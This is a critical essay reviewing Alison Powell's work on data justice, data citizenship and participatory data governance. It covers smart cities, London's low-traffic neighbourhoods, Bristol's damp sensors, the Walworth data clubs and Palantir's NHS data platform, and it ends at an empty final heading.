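# Alison Powell on data justice, data citizenship and participatory governance

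## Data justice and Powell's place in it

Alison Powell is an associate professor of media and communications at the London School of Economics (LSE). Powell studies how data systems change public life and whose knowledge counts when institutions design and govern technology. Powell completed a doctorate at Concordia University in 2008, held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Oxford Internet Institute, and joined LSE in 2010. Powell's book *Undoing Optimization* (2021) is about civic action in smart cities, which authorities manage partly through networks, sensors and data analysis. According to LSE, Powell directed JUST AI, a British research network on data and AI ethics, from 2019 to 2023, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research institute for data and AI) and public funders. Much of this work overlaps with data justice, a field that studies whether data systems treat people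 fairly, as part of wider questions about power and inequality.

Data justice developed in response to datafication, the turning of more of social life into data that organisations can store, analyse and act on. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, describe a case from a 2018 data protection conference in which an AI application calculated the average speed at which production-line workers did a task, and those who fell below the average lost their jobs. The system could do this by sorting workers, without anyone learning their secrets. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, follow the communication scholar Oscar Gandy in treating sorting, as well as monitoring, as a means of control. Privacy law can apply late in such cases. The production-line figures counted as personal data, and so fell under European data protection law, only when their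 use harmed someone.

Data ethics is another approach to the same cases. As an academic subject, it studies moral problems raised by data, algorithms and related practices. In companies and governments, the term usually means principles, codes of conduct and review boards. *Making sense of data ethics*, a study of European policy debates from 2015 to 2018, found that policymakers had no shared definition of it. In the production line case, an ethics reviewer might ask whether the measurements were accurate and whether the workers knew about them. A data justice scholar would also ask why the employer alone could decide what good work was, and which workers are usually subject to such systems. The two approaches overlap, since ethicists can ask about power too.

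### Two accounts of data justice

In the 2017 article "What Is Data Justice?", Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University gave an early definition of data justice as fairness in how people's digital data make them visible, represent them and shape their treatment. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero summarise Taylor's account as having three pillars, which are visibility, engagement with technology and non-discrimination. The first covers people's interest in being seen and represented, and also in withdrawing from a database. The second covers both using a technology and choosing to stay out of it. The third concerns the new and often complicated ways data systems can discriminate.

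Orange's "Data for Development" challenge in Senegal shows how the pillars work. The French telecoms company opened mobile phone data to researchers. Such records can make badly served people more visible to planners by showing where they live and travel, but they can also show the police where a crowd has gathered. Few customers can leave the dataset without giving up their phones. A map of movement could also become the basis for treating one district worse than another. Taylor and Dencik count Orange among the better cases because it brought local representatives onto an ethical advisory board. That still does not settle who gets to decide how data make people visible, and with what claim to legitimacy, a question Taylor raised in the 2019 interview *Global Data Justice*.

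Lina Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff University came to the subject from political activism. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on mass surveillance. Dencik, Hintz and Cable, in *Towards data justice?* (2016), observed that resistance afterwards centred on encryption and on lobbying for privacy and data protection. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero later criticised that emphasis for suggesting that mass data collection affects everyone equally, when the burdens fall overwhelmingly on poor and marginalised groups. They therefore start from social justice and political economy, asking who owns and profits from data systems and which older inequalities those systems continue. On this view, bias in an algorithm is structural, so correcting the training data will not remove it, and the remedy may have nothing to do with data.

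Their example is SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to flag people as possible welfare cheats. A privacy campaigner might object to the amount of data it combined, while the Cardiff objection would be that the state had aimed it at people who depend on benefits and had no say in it. A coalition of welfare and digital rights groups took the government to court and won on human rights grounds. This is the best-known victory in this literature, but it relied on the sort of legal claim that Dencik thinks too narrow. In *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, written after a move to Goldsmiths, Dencik (2025) grants that human rights can cover a broad range of harms, but argues that European policymakers, companies and campaigners have mostly translated justice into individual rights and market corrections, with privacy ranking above racism and poverty.

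### Who captured "data ethics"

Taylor and Dencik studied what companies do when they say they are doing ethics. Between 2014 and 2019, they conducted interviews and observation at mobile operators, data consultancies and policy events. In a last round of eight interviews, they spoke to campaigners, an ethicist and people who ran or sat on corporate ethics programmes.

They found that corporate codes cover what they call micro-ethics, or how an individual employee should handle data. The codes leave out macro-ethics, which concerns how society should govern a technology and where it should set limits. An engineer can respect privacy and collect as little data as possible while the firm sells tools for discriminatory policing. Palantir, the US data analytics company, set up a civil liberties board in 2012 along with an internal privacy team. A director of that team told the researchers that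 its work helped the company hire graduates who would otherwise refuse to join. Asked whether the board or the team could stop a project, the director replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto."

The paper also argues that firms use ethics to hold off regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, told the European Parliament in 2019 that industry members had insisted on removing the words "red lines" from the group's document. Metzinger said that long ethical debates suit companies because they delay enforceable law, and Javier Ruiz of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, said much the same. Both men are critics of the practice, and the paper reports considerable variation between firms, so it is good evidence that companies have used ethics this way but weaker evidence of how many do. One counterexample is the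 review panel at DeepMind Health, part of Google's AI subsidiary. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements, could hire outside investigators and criticised the company in public. The panel ended in 2018, when Google absorbed the unit.

In *Data Ethics in Practice*, a chapter on smart cities, Powell similarly argues that powerful actors have captured the phrase "data ethics" and use it to make existing business models look legitimate and new laws look unnecessary. The chapter does not list Taylor and Dencik's paper in its references, but both works mention Google's 2019 AI ethics council, which the company scrapped almost immediately after announcing it. Powell adds that organisations often put off ethical questions until they have already collected the data, or hand those questions to the people in charge of compliance.

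The two works recommend different next steps. Taylor and Dencik want enforceable regulation and business models that serve the public interest. Powell also thinks regulation matters, but recommends treating ethics as practice, which means judging data ethics by what people do with data and giving little weight to the principles they declare. Both works discuss Palantir. Taylor and Dencik read the company's ethics statement and interviewed its staff, while Powell looks at how it got into the National Health Service. In April 2020 emergency legislation suspended the usual procurement rules so that the government could buy protective equipment, and Palantir won a pandemic data contract at what Powell calls an artificially low cost. Powell infers that the company wanted to make its systems part of the health service's infrastructure. The government removed Palantir from a health and social care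 contract in 2021, after a public outcry that the campaign group Foxglove helped to raise.

In *Addressing ethical gaps in ‘Technology for Good’* (2022), Powell, Ustek-Spilda and two colleagues respond to the risk that ethics as practice could easily become praise for well-meaning individuals. Between 2017 and 2020 they followed European start-ups that made connected devices, logging more than 100 fieldwork instances. An interface designer told them that brand and marketing managers "interrupt" ethical design because they want more customer data, an obstacle that a designer cannot overcome through good character alone. They propose combining virtue ethics, which is about character, with the capability approach, which asks what people are actually free to do and be, and with an ethics of care. They offer these as ways to see where an organisation falls short, and do not set a standard it must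 meet.

### The JUST AI publication map

Powell suspected from the beginning that talk of ethics had crowded out talk of justice. A post marking the launch of JUST AI included the complaint that high-level principles squeeze out social, economic and racial justice. If so, academic publishing should show some trace of it. The network then began mapping the field.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping AI and data ethics* describes the early method. The team surveyed UK researchers and reviewed the literature to develop its search terms. It searched Web of Science, an academic database, for four phrases ("AI ethics", "data ethics", "data justice" and "responsible AI"), then drew networks linking papers to authors and to journals. The four literatures fell into largely distinct clusters, and only a handful of journals, such as *Information, Communication and Society*, connected them. A wider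 set of maps used affiliations, co-authorship and author keywords from thousands of papers, including preprints.

Powell (2021) reported in *JUST AI* that when the team looked specifically at justice, it found a small number of papers that used "data justice" as a concept of its own. In the network picture, these papers sat apart from work on justice within AI ethics, and few authors connected the two. The team read the papers and found that even this small group drew on different understandings and histories of justice. The mapping also suggested that racial justice was marginal to the field, which led JUST AI to seek funding for fellowships.

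The picture shows little more than who wrote what, because its only dots are papers and authors. Two groups could read and argue with each other for years and still appear far apart. The search terms also account for some of the separation. Taylor and Dencik's paper lists "data ethics" and "business ethics" among its keywords, so a keyword search could group it with work on ethics, even though two data justice scholars wrote it as a criticism of ethics. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that much relevant discussion never uses the word "ethics", and that this may be especially true of the perspectives the project most wanted to include. A database of journal articles also contains hardly any trace of campaigns and court cases like the one over SyRI.

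Powell's post gives no count of the connecting authors and no comparison with the distance between other neighbouring topics, so "rather disconnected" is a judgement by eye. The map also can't show why the gap exists. Principles may indeed have displaced justice, or academics may simply publish within their own disciplines, as earlier bibliometric studies of computer ethics found.

Powell says that no map is complete or objective. Hickman, Powell and Bard (2021), in *The JUST AI network*, go further and say that research makes a network appear instead of describing one that already exists. The more the mapping helped to create the network, the less it shows about the state of the field beforehand. It seems fair to treat the map as a reason to look more closely at the field, and not as a measurement of it.

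### Doing without a general test

Powell shares Dencik's concern with structural power and Taylor's interest in who gets seen and on what terms. Unlike them, Powell starts from local practice and epistemic justice, which means treating people fairly as knowers, so that others hear their knowledge and give it due weight. Powell applies this idea in a research method called data walking. A group walks through a neighbourhood in assigned roles, such as observer, interviewer or map-maker, and has to agree along the way on what counts as data there. Powell wants participants to find out that digital records are only one kind of urban data, and that decisions about what to record and what to ignore always depend on somebody's expertise. Powell brings the same interest to data citizenship, the civic action that people take through data or in response to it.

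Powell's work does not include a general test that an outsider could use to judge whether a data system is just. Taylor's pillars come closer to one. Dencik also declines to supply one, drawing on a socialist tradition that prefers critique to blueprints of an ideal society. LSE mentions principles that Powell is developing (reciprocity, temporality and repairability), but describes them as ideas still to be worked out and tried with communities and public bodies.

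There are decent reasons to work this way. Powell argues that questions of justice, unlike questions of compliance, are spread out over time and depend on context. Taylor and Dencik found a related problem inside companies, where employees told to "be fair" will each interpret the phrase differently, but employees given an exact list of harms may feel free to do anything not on it. According to the *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report*, prepared for a 2021 summit, the first wave of data justice research took its problems and remedies mainly from Anglo-European academics. A universal test from the same people would settle in advance whose evidence counts, which Powell warns against with her idea of epistemic justice.

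Taylor and Dencik, however, warn that ethical reflection without philosophical structure becomes relativist and adopts the norms of the place where it happens. They had technology firms in mind, but a residents' group can also settle on a practice that is unfair to a minority of the residents. Courts need standards as well. The Dutch claimants won their case against SyRI by appealing to rights that hold for everyone, and a person with no organised community nearby may have only such rights to appeal to.

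Dencik cites a more modest demand from the economist Amartya Sen, that a theory of justice for practical use must include ways of judging how to reduce injustice, even if it never describes a perfectly just society. Powell only partly meets this demand. In discussing Palantir, Powell objects that the public loses the collective value of its health data and that trust in data systems wears away. Those are criteria, but Powell does not rank them or say what kind of contract would satisfy them. Others have since tried to be more definite, for instance with a 2025 set of benchmarks for just data governance.

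Powell's approach is well suited to finding harms that nobody had thought to list. It gives much less help to a regulator who must approve or reject a system on a short deadline, or to a claimant contesting a decision. Powell's own commitments do suggest a criterion that both could use, which is whether anything the affected people knew could have changed the decision. They could apply it without claiming to know what justice requires everywhere.

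## What data citizenship means

Powell's definition of data citizenship covers both action through data and action in response to data systems. A resident acts through data by reporting a pothole on FixMyStreet, a website that passes such reports to British councils, and responds to data systems by campaigning against traffic cameras. Checking a council's published spending also counts. In *Undoing optimization*, Powell (2021) calls these "de facto forms of citizenship" and sees in them a contest over how cities should be governed and who should hold civic power.

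The term "data citizenship" covers behaviour that Powell dislikes as well as behaviour she admires. A commuter who keeps using a transport app, and so keeps supplying data, fits one official idea of the good data citizen. Powell wants to know how such ideas shape what people do in public life.

### Related ideas

Legal citizenship is a status that a state grants, along with rights such as voting and living in the country. People of any nationality can use FixMyStreet, so a foreign national can be an active data citizen, while a British citizen who stays offline may hardly be one. This de facto citizenship is also less secure than legal citizenship, because reporting potholes doesn't give anyone a vote on the repairs budget, and the council could stop reading the reports at any time.

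Data protection law treats people as "data subjects", the people whom personal data is about. The pothole reporter could ask the website for a copy of the name and email address it holds, or ask it to erase them. But information about a pothole is not personal data, and these rights give the reporter no say over which streets the council repairs first. *The right to the city and data protection* (Breuer and Pierson, 2021) discusses data protection alongside the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's older idea that inhabitants should help make the city they live in. Powell's concern is closer to Lefebvre's idea than to data protection.

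Data activism is narrower than data citizenship, since it means deliberate political work with data or against its collection. If neighbours pooled their pothole reports to prove that the council fixed rich streets first, they would be data activists as well as data citizens. The commuter with the transport app is not an activist, and may not think of the app as civic. Because data citizenship covers both campaigners and people with little choice about an app, the term can make compliance sound like participation, and it is hard to say where civic action stops.

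Education researchers use the same phrase differently. *Data citizenship* (Carmi, Yates and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a framework for what people need to understand and do in a society that runs on data. "Data thinking" is critical understanding, such as knowing why companies collect data. "Data doing" is everyday handling, such as deleting data. "Data participation" is taking active steps, often with others, such as helping a friend protect their privacy. The team designed a UK survey of up to 1,500 home interviews around these ideas. Only 10% of internet users were in the group likely to do everything online, including politics. People with less education and lower social status were less likely to help others stay safe online or encourage them to check facts.

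Carmi and colleagues do not treat these as purely individual skills. They criticise literacy policy for putting the burden on individuals, and they study "networks of literacy", the friends, relatives and neighbours with whom people learn. Carmi and Yates (2021), in a later paper also called *Data Citizenship*, focus on the imbalance of power between citizens and the technology companies and governments that use their data. Their politics are therefore close to Powell's, but they ask what people should be able to do, so that somebody can help them learn it, while Powell asks what assumptions about citizens are already built into a technology. Even a very data-literate resident could be limited by a council that only accepts comments pinned to an online map.

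### From "Big data from the bottom up" to the smart city

The idea grew out of a disagreement with early critics of big data, many of whom wrote about "algorithmic power" and treated ordinary people mostly as its targets. Powell and Nick Couldry, a media theorist at LSE, thought this left out too much. In *Big data from the bottom up* (Couldry and Powell, 2014), they called for more attention to agency and reflexivity, or people's capacity to act and to reflect on what they are doing. They proposed studying how community organisations and others use analytics for their own ends, and how people try to build an information economy more open to civic intervention, for instance in environmental work. They suggested connecting these studies through the value of "voice", which in Couldry's work means people's ability to give an account of their lives and have it matter.

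Powell applied the subject to cities the same year in *'Datafication', transparency, and good governance of the data city* (2014). The paper is about how openness and transparency change who holds power over urban data, at a time when globalisation had already altered the practice of citizenship. In the 2021 book, people still act in their own interests, but Powell focuses more on how each technology determines the conditions under which they can act.

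The book describes smart cities as a series of technological layers, each dependent on the one before. The first was the city of connectivity. In the late 1990s, policymakers imagined a networked citizen who would buy internet access and use it to connect with other people and with government. Some people built their own networks. *Technology and civic engagement*, Fairbairn's summary of the book's launch event, describes how members of Berlin's Freifunk project learned to link their apartment buildings by wireless in the early 2000s, when internet companies struggled to serve neighbourhoods that the Wall had once divided. A similar group in Athens ran its own chat, apps and file sharing on a network almost entirely separate from the internet, though it did not last long.

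The data city relied on those connections, because connected people and vehicles leave records. Its good citizens supply data, as commuters do, or examine government datasets to hold officials to account. The sensing city then added devices that constantly measure things like air and noise. Its planners hope for attentive citizens who log data and respond to feedback. Residents of Knowle West in Bristol tried to adapt this role to their own needs by using damp sensors.

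### The argument against optimisation

Powell's argument starts from what she calls the techno-systemic frame, the assumption that quantitative data and its analysis are the best way to understand and run city life. Governments and firms that accept it tend to pursue optimisation, which means improving some measured quantity within set limits. A traffic system that minimises average journey time, for example, could succeed by sending most of the cars down one street, because the average doesn't measure what it is like to live there. Somebody chose both the measure and the limits. In a post summarising the book, Powell says the main question to ask of any such system is "for whom is this not optimal".

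But good measurement saves money and prevents accidents. An essay excerpted in The Living Library's *Good data make better cities* gives the example of finding out which bridges need maintenance before they fail. It also argues that a city that does many small things right will earn the trust it needs for big ones. Powell's question does not refute the case for measurement, since hardly anyone loses when a bridge is kept safe. Her argument is strongest for decisions that move a burden from one group to another. It is weaker for maintenance, though a city still has to decide whose bridge to repair first.

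Once officials think in this frame, citizens come under pressure to put their case in data. Powell thinks auditing can backfire for this reason, because people who audit a council may supply arguments for cutting whatever is hard to count. A council can easily count FixMyStreet reports, but not the long-term value of a library or a community centre. The opposing view is that numbers help people whom officials would otherwise ignore. Officials find it harder to dismiss residents who have a year of pollution readings than residents who only have a complaint, and residents who can ring a councillor at home need such readings less. Citizens can also press a case without data. They still vote, march and sue, and the Dutch claimants beat SyRI by arguing about rights.

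Powell next claims that all this narrows citizenship itself. The ideal citizen becomes a contributor of data to efficient services, and officials tend to make the decisions that the available data makes easy. Anything unmeasured is left out, and the question of whether a service should exist at all may be too. But every channel for participation leaves something out. A public meeting on a weekday evening favours confident speakers without children to look after. Showing that data systems narrow participation would require comparing them with the channels they replaced. The Berlin and Athens networks also suggest that people can do more with a role than its designers planned. Powell accepts this, and writes that each layer of technology also produced radical possibilities.

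Powell's remedy is to make room for friction, or conflict over what data means, whether it is reliable and whose knowledge counts. She borrows the idea from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who described how tense encounters create relationships in which people negotiate. If residents can dispute a sensor reading, officials may learn what the sensor missed, and residents have more reason to accept the result.

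One of Powell's examples is Connected Seeds, a project that researchers at Queen Mary University of London ran with Spitalfields City Farm. It combined sensor data on growing conditions with stories from "seed guardians", who came from many parts of the world and grew different plants in and around the farm. The sensor data had gaps and errors and made little sense alone. The growers supplied much of what was missing by describing where they grew up and what went well or badly. In the abstract for a talk at Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Powell describes sensor systems that fail but still reveal living knowledge.

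The farm is an easy test, however, because nobody lost a home or a bus route when the growers disagreed with the sensor readings. When people do stand to lose something, a long argument favours those with the time and stamina to continue it, and somebody still has to make a decision.

### Minimum viable datafication

The conclusion of *Undoing optimization* is called "The Right to Minimum Viable Datafication". The phrase plays on "minimum viable product", a start-up term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. Under such a right, designers would build services that gather less data, and would make it a priority to keep those services viable over time and in different settings. A council applying this idea might ask whether a library needs to log each visitor or could manage with a weekly headcount, and what would happen to the service if the software company closed.

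European data protection law already bars organisations from collecting more personal data than their purpose requires. Powell's right seems to go further, because people could also use it to challenge the purpose itself, and it could cover readings of streets and air that identify nobody.

Collecting less can also hide injustice. A council with no records of disability or income cannot tell whether a new road layout makes life worse for disabled or poor residents. People sometimes need institutions to see them, as Taylor recognises in writing about data justice. Without some rule about how much data is enough, a company could call almost any amount "viable".

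### London's low-traffic neighbourhoods

Powell later applied the argument about friction to a dispute with far more at stake, over London's low-traffic neighbourhoods. In these schemes, councils use barriers or cameras to stop drivers from cutting through residential streets. London's authorities set up 101 of them in 2020 and 2021, introducing them as experiments during the first pandemic restrictions. Public consultations began only in 2021. Opposition was substantial, and two boroughs abandoned their plans.

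In *Data-Based Frictions in Civic Action*, Powell (2024) treats the schemes as smart city policy. Officials chose the areas using air pollution readings and the density of certain types of road. Cameras read number plates, and drivers who entered were fined automatically. Councils encouraged residents to take part through online surveys, meetings and maps they could comment on. Powell studied posts from June 2021 into 2022 in a Facebook group of about 2,500 people, which described itself as a group of residents "adversely affected and deeply concerned" by the schemes in one borough. She looked for recurring themes and paraphrased posts instead of quoting them, to protect members' identities.

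In the early threads, members challenged the data. One did not trust the surveys. Another suspected a supporter of filling the comment map with points. One complaint was that councillors had dismissed a different map as unrepresentative because most of its entries were critical. Members then produced their own evidence. They posted photos and videos of traffic jams, including footage from upstairs windows that appeared to show long queues near a primary school. Eight volunteers spent two hours each under a new camera, warning drivers about the fine, and logged every conversation for the group. Some of the drivers joined it. Powell (2024) calls members' contributions "vernacular data" in a companion article, *Objectivity vs affect*.

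Members also said the schemes were unfair. One took the council to court, arguing that the rollout violated their rights as a disabled person, and eventually lost at the Supreme Court. Others argued that poorer people lived on the main roads and missed the benefits, but Powell says demographic, traffic and air quality data do not support this claim. Over time, members called councillors corrupt and posted a diagram linking them to cycling groups. They also began to share Conservative campaign material, in an area where the party had seldom done well. In the companion article, Powell reports that strong statements of feeling came to support conspiratorial content.

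Much of this fits the claim that people must argue in data, since members who rejected the official figures answered with footage and logs. But access to data settled little elsewhere in the dispute. In TransportXtra's *Social media disappearing traffic and social justice*, a co-author of a 1998 study on what happens to traffic when roads lose capacity recalls both sides citing the study on Twitter. Verlinghieri and colleagues (2025) note that research has found the schemes' impacts to be generally positive, while members of the public routinely contest what counts as data.

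### Friction after the study

The study led Powell to revise the book's argument. According to the abstract of *Data-based frictions in civic action*, her earlier work had found that allowing friction might make citizen involvement deeper or more legitimate. Powell now distinguishes agonistic friction, in which opponents fight hard but accept each other as legitimate, from antagonistic friction, in which they treat each other as enemies. She argues that strong feelings turn into antagonism when the official process has no place for them. Members of the group came to see all government data as illegitimate and themselves as locals shut out by an elite.

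Friction is therefore useful only under certain conditions. Powell asks for reciprocity between officials and residents, the capacity to reverse decisions, and a role for citizens in helping to define which data matter most. In *Unintended Consequences of Data-driven public participation*, an earlier version of the companion article, she argues more generally that dissenting uses of data can add to polarisation unless certain conditions are met.

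This amendment is sensible, but it leaves officials with a hard problem when measurements contradict something residents are sure of. A council can take a disabled driver's longer journeys seriously and still have to tell the group that it is wrong about who lives on the main roads. Powell advises valuing many kinds of knowledge while also communicating "information that cannot be intuited". Minimum viable datafication would then have to include enough data to check claims about who bears the burden.

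Powell's description of the polarisation is more convincing than her explanation of it. She thinks members' views hardened because the process gave them no way to act on their opposition. But the group was for people who already objected to the schemes, and Powell acknowledges that it does not represent the range of local views. Residents who complained, got a decent answer and calmed down would probably never have joined. Some members were already distrustful in the early threads, months after the first schemes began, so the posts cannot show what they thought beforehand. The study also had no second borough with better consultation for comparison.

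Members were also frustrated with pandemic restrictions, and a local election was approaching. Conservative leaflets presented the schemes as an attack on freedom, and many of the news stories in the group came from a taxi drivers' lobby. A few prolific members did much of the linking of traffic data to party politics. Any of these might have soured the group even if the council had answered every comment.

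It is also unclear what would have counted as listening. A council can hear an objection and reject it for good reasons, and the Facebook posts record only how the outcome felt to the people who lost. Some members might have accepted only the removal of the cameras.

Furlong, Brook and colleagues (2025) used broader evidence, combining election data with councillors' tweets to study whether support for the schemes affected incumbents' chances of re-election. They say evidence on this question is still limited. To test Powell's explanation, researchers could survey random samples of residents before and after a scheme, in boroughs that consulted first and boroughs that consulted later. They should also include places that dropped their plans. If opponents who got their way remained just as distrustful, a failure to listen would be a poor explanation for their distrust.

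## Community control over data

One of Powell's conditions for useful friction was that citizens help define which data matter. In the chapter *Data Ethics in Practice*, she describes attempts to do this in single streets and neighbourhoods. She also follows Palantir's work for the National Health Service (NHS), whose data cover nearly everyone in the country. The local attempts are hard to connect to the national case, since residents can agree on what to do with their own data and still have no influence over what a hospital does with their medical records.

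### Data walks

At the start of a data walk, the group agrees on what to count as "data". On a shopping street, that might include an air quality monitor, the number of empty shops and the smell from a drain. The participants then set off in assigned roles. The navigator leads the way, the observer notes what the group passes, the interviewer talks to people, the map-maker marks where things are and the photographer takes pictures.

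The word "data" originally meant "what is given", but Powell points out that "not all data are given to all". Residents rarely decide which parts of their surroundings are recorded, but on a data walk they do. The interviewer and the photographer may return with quite different accounts of the same corner.

Powell suggests that data walks could replace standard consultation in urban planning. A walk could change the questions planners ask. If a council intends to count pedestrians and the group notices that older people have nowhere to sit, the council can learn this before it designs the survey. But a single walk can't show whether the air has got worse since last year, and nobody has to act on what the group finds.

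The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory data stewardship* (2021) sets out a scale for judging how much power such exercises give people. It runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them, which means that institutions act in line with people's decisions. A walk run by researchers counts as consultation if planners listen to the group and reply. It could rank higher only if the planners agreed beforehand to let the findings shape the plan.

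### Damp in Knowle West

Residents of Knowle West, a Bristol neighbourhood with damp, poor-quality housing, collected their own sensor data in a pilot study. The plan was to pool the readings in a "commons", a store shared by everyone with a stake in them. That included social housing residents and private tenants living with damp, and some small business owners who hoped to make money from data about building conditions. The council was also meant to use the data. It had cut costs and dismissed the inspector who used to judge whether a home had damp or just humid air.

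A sensor reading does not easily replace that judgement. Moisture can come from a leaking wall or from laundry drying indoors, and the source affects whether the landlord or the tenant gets the blame. The groups disagreed about what the readings meant and how to use them. They also differed in their ability to turn data into money, power or a change in what officials accepted as true.

Powell argues that these disputes led technical experts, community leaders and residents in bad housing to form an alliance once they recognised what the council could no longer do. There had been little sense of a shared problem before the sensing began, but the data made damp a political issue that residents could raise with the council.

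This is probably Powell's best example of productive friction, because the participants had more to lose than the growers at Spitalfields City Farm. She describes a change in relationships, but does not report that anyone repaired a home or rehired the inspector. Residents also used their own time to produce a rougher version of a judgement that a paid official used to make. A council could wrongly conclude that volunteers with sensors are enough, and cut the next inspector.

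### The Walworth plan

Powell's plan for Walworth, in south London, would give residents a lasting organisation. It uses "data clubs", mutual aid groups whose members save money together and discuss their data. Small mutual aid groups have formed in Glasgow, Rotterdam, Birmingham and London. The women in the Glasgow groups make small loans to each other and have begun to share data from wearables and apps. Powell says this helps relieve the shame of people who have blamed themselves for high stress. A woman who finds that the others also sleep badly may stop blaming herself for it.

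Powell joined Ratio Research, which studies trust and belonging in public services, to prepare for clubs in Walworth. The neighbourhood has 40,000 people, of whom 83% are in the most deprived fifth of the national population and 52% are from Black or minority ethnic backgrounds. There could be up to 15 clubs of 20 people. Members would save £1 to £5 a week in a club bank account, where they would also receive £70 a year. They would keep in touch by WhatsApp, collect data on community and health, and meet every two weeks to discuss what the data meant and make loans to each other.

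At full size, the clubs would have 300 members, or 0.75% of residents. If the £70 is for each member, the payments would total £21,000 a year, which is cheap for a project of this kind. Someone saving £1 a week would put in £52 a year, less than the scheme would add. The low share of residents hardly matters while members discuss their own sleep or step counts, but it matters more when they collect data about the community, because those data would also describe some of the other 39,700 residents.

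Powell imagines a neighbourhood ethics committee that would link the clubs and help them design rules for collecting, governing and perhaps sharing data. It might also support new local services, or help residents gather evidence for a difficult conversation with the council, as happened in Knowle West.

Nearly all of this was still a plan when Powell wrote. The team had run a "data stall" at a community event and talked to some residents, mostly from a few blocks around a single street. These residents associated data with connection, and wanted to know who lived nearby and whether they had anything in common, such as being mothers. Many wanted to share stories about the area's history, and some wanted data that could help them influence decisions about green space, waste or local services. The council's information and Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, didn't quite meet these needs.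 These findings are useful evidence of what people want, but they can't show that a club or a committee would work. Neither Powell nor Ratio Research appears to have published an evaluation of the clubs since.

The committee is the least developed part of the plan. Powell does not say who would choose its members, or whether it could stop a club from doing something harmful. That could matter quite soon, because she thinks clubs might set terms for selling data. In a neighbourhood this poor, some members would find it hard to turn down an offer. The plan also ties data to money, so someone who no longer wanted to share health readings might have to leave the group that lends to them. A rule that members can stop sharing data without losing access to loans would prevent this.

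### Palantir and the NHS since 2022

Powell's account of Palantir ends in 2022, when the company bid for a much larger role in the NHS after losing a health and social care contract in 2021. She objects that the public loses the collective value of its health data, and that dashboards, the screens that summarise complicated data for managers, give power to the people who build them. Those people decide what to treat as data and how to standardise it, and a tidy display can hide how unreliable the figures are.

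Powell also warns of bias, saying that Palantir's systems "will have been trained on healthcare data from the United States", where many poor and minority patients lack effective access to care. She offers no evidence for this, so the bias is a possibility to check rather than a known fault.

In November 2023 NHS England awarded a consortium led by Palantir a contract for the Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. Tom Powell (2026), in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that the platform sits on top of existing records and lets staff see them together, for instance to match patients with free operating theatres. Each participating hospital trust or integrated care board (the body that plans health services for an area) has its own version and is the "data controller" for it, legally responsible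 for how and why people use the data.

This arrangement partly answers Alison Powell's objection about collective value, since the records do not become Palantir's property, but it does not answer her point about dashboards. Palantir credits its software with more than 110,000 additional operations and a 15% cut in discharge delays for long-stay patients. But *Palantir NHS data platform unused at 29 trusts listed as benefiting* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, reports that 29 trusts on a list of those benefiting from the platform said they did not use it. The figure for operations may still be correct, but the trusts' statements show that people in hospitals can know things that a national summary gets wrong.

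Ministers could have let Palantir's NHS contract end after its first three years, in March 2027, as two parliamentary committees wanted. One of them, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, recommended building a replacement in-house or finding a British supplier in *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith instead announced a two-year extension, calling it "a bridge, not the destination". Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the search for a new contract will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid, so the company might still run the platform after 2029.

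Foxglove, which had campaigned against Palantir's earlier contract, saw the announcement as a possible step forward, but Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, complained on its behalf that ministers could have ended the contract immediately. EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, a campaign page run by doctors, gives continuity of care as the government's reason for waiting. Ministers had a legal way out and still thought they needed two more years, which gives some support to Powell's inference that Palantir took its cheap pandemic contract to become part of the infrastructure. However, replacing any large supplier takes time, so the delay is better evidence of dependence than of Palantir's motives in 2020.

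### What local bodies can do

Only ministers can decide whether to extend the contract, according to NHS England's *Contract explainer*. When campaigners asked Hackney's hospital trust to reject the platform, local politicians replied that the council was "not a decision maker", Hackney Citizen reported in *Campaigners urge Hackney NHS Trust to to reject 'shocking' data sharing program*.

Some councils objected anyway. On 24 June 2026, Sheffield's councillors voted by 62 to 1, with 13 abstentions, to ask ministers to end the contract and local NHS organisations to stop connecting to the platform. In Digital Health's *Sheffield first council to oppose NHS FDP Palantir contract*, a local doctor describes a year of campaigning by health workers and patients before the vote. Rotherham's councillors passed a similar motion in July. The votes were not binding, and Sheffield's main hospital trust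 was not adopting the platform at the time because it was installing a different records system.

Local health boards have more power, because they can decline to use the platform. Byline Times' *Growing Number of Councils Speak Out Against Palantir's NHS Data Deal* (2026) reports that Greater Manchester's board opted out in 2025, citing a lack of evidence of benefits, and preferred a system developed by British universities, NHS clinicians and technology firms. But boards may lose this freedom. In January, the health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in a written answer, *NHS England* (2026), that the government had not formally mandated the platform. In April, he said in *NHS* (2026) that under planning guidance every trust and board is expected to join the platform and start using its main tools by 2028/29.

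An elected official with authority over a contract can do much more. In May 2026 London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a deal between Palantir and the Metropolitan Police, and Palantir sued.

A Walworth ethics committee would have no such authority. The local health board, NHS South East London, could in principle listen to residents before deciding how to use its own version of the platform. However, in its *Statement on the national NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026), the board described the programme as nationally led, said it would not answer individual enquiries about it, and told people to contact NHS England.

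NHS England has a group that questions the programme. The minutes in NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* list the Patients Association, the British Medical Association and other national organisations at a November 2025 meeting, but no neighbourhood groups. Residents therefore depend on national bodies or political pressure to raise their concerns. Political pressure may have helped produce the promise of a new tender, but MPs, doctors and campaigners were all pressing at once, so it is impossible to say how much the councils added.

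### Scale and care

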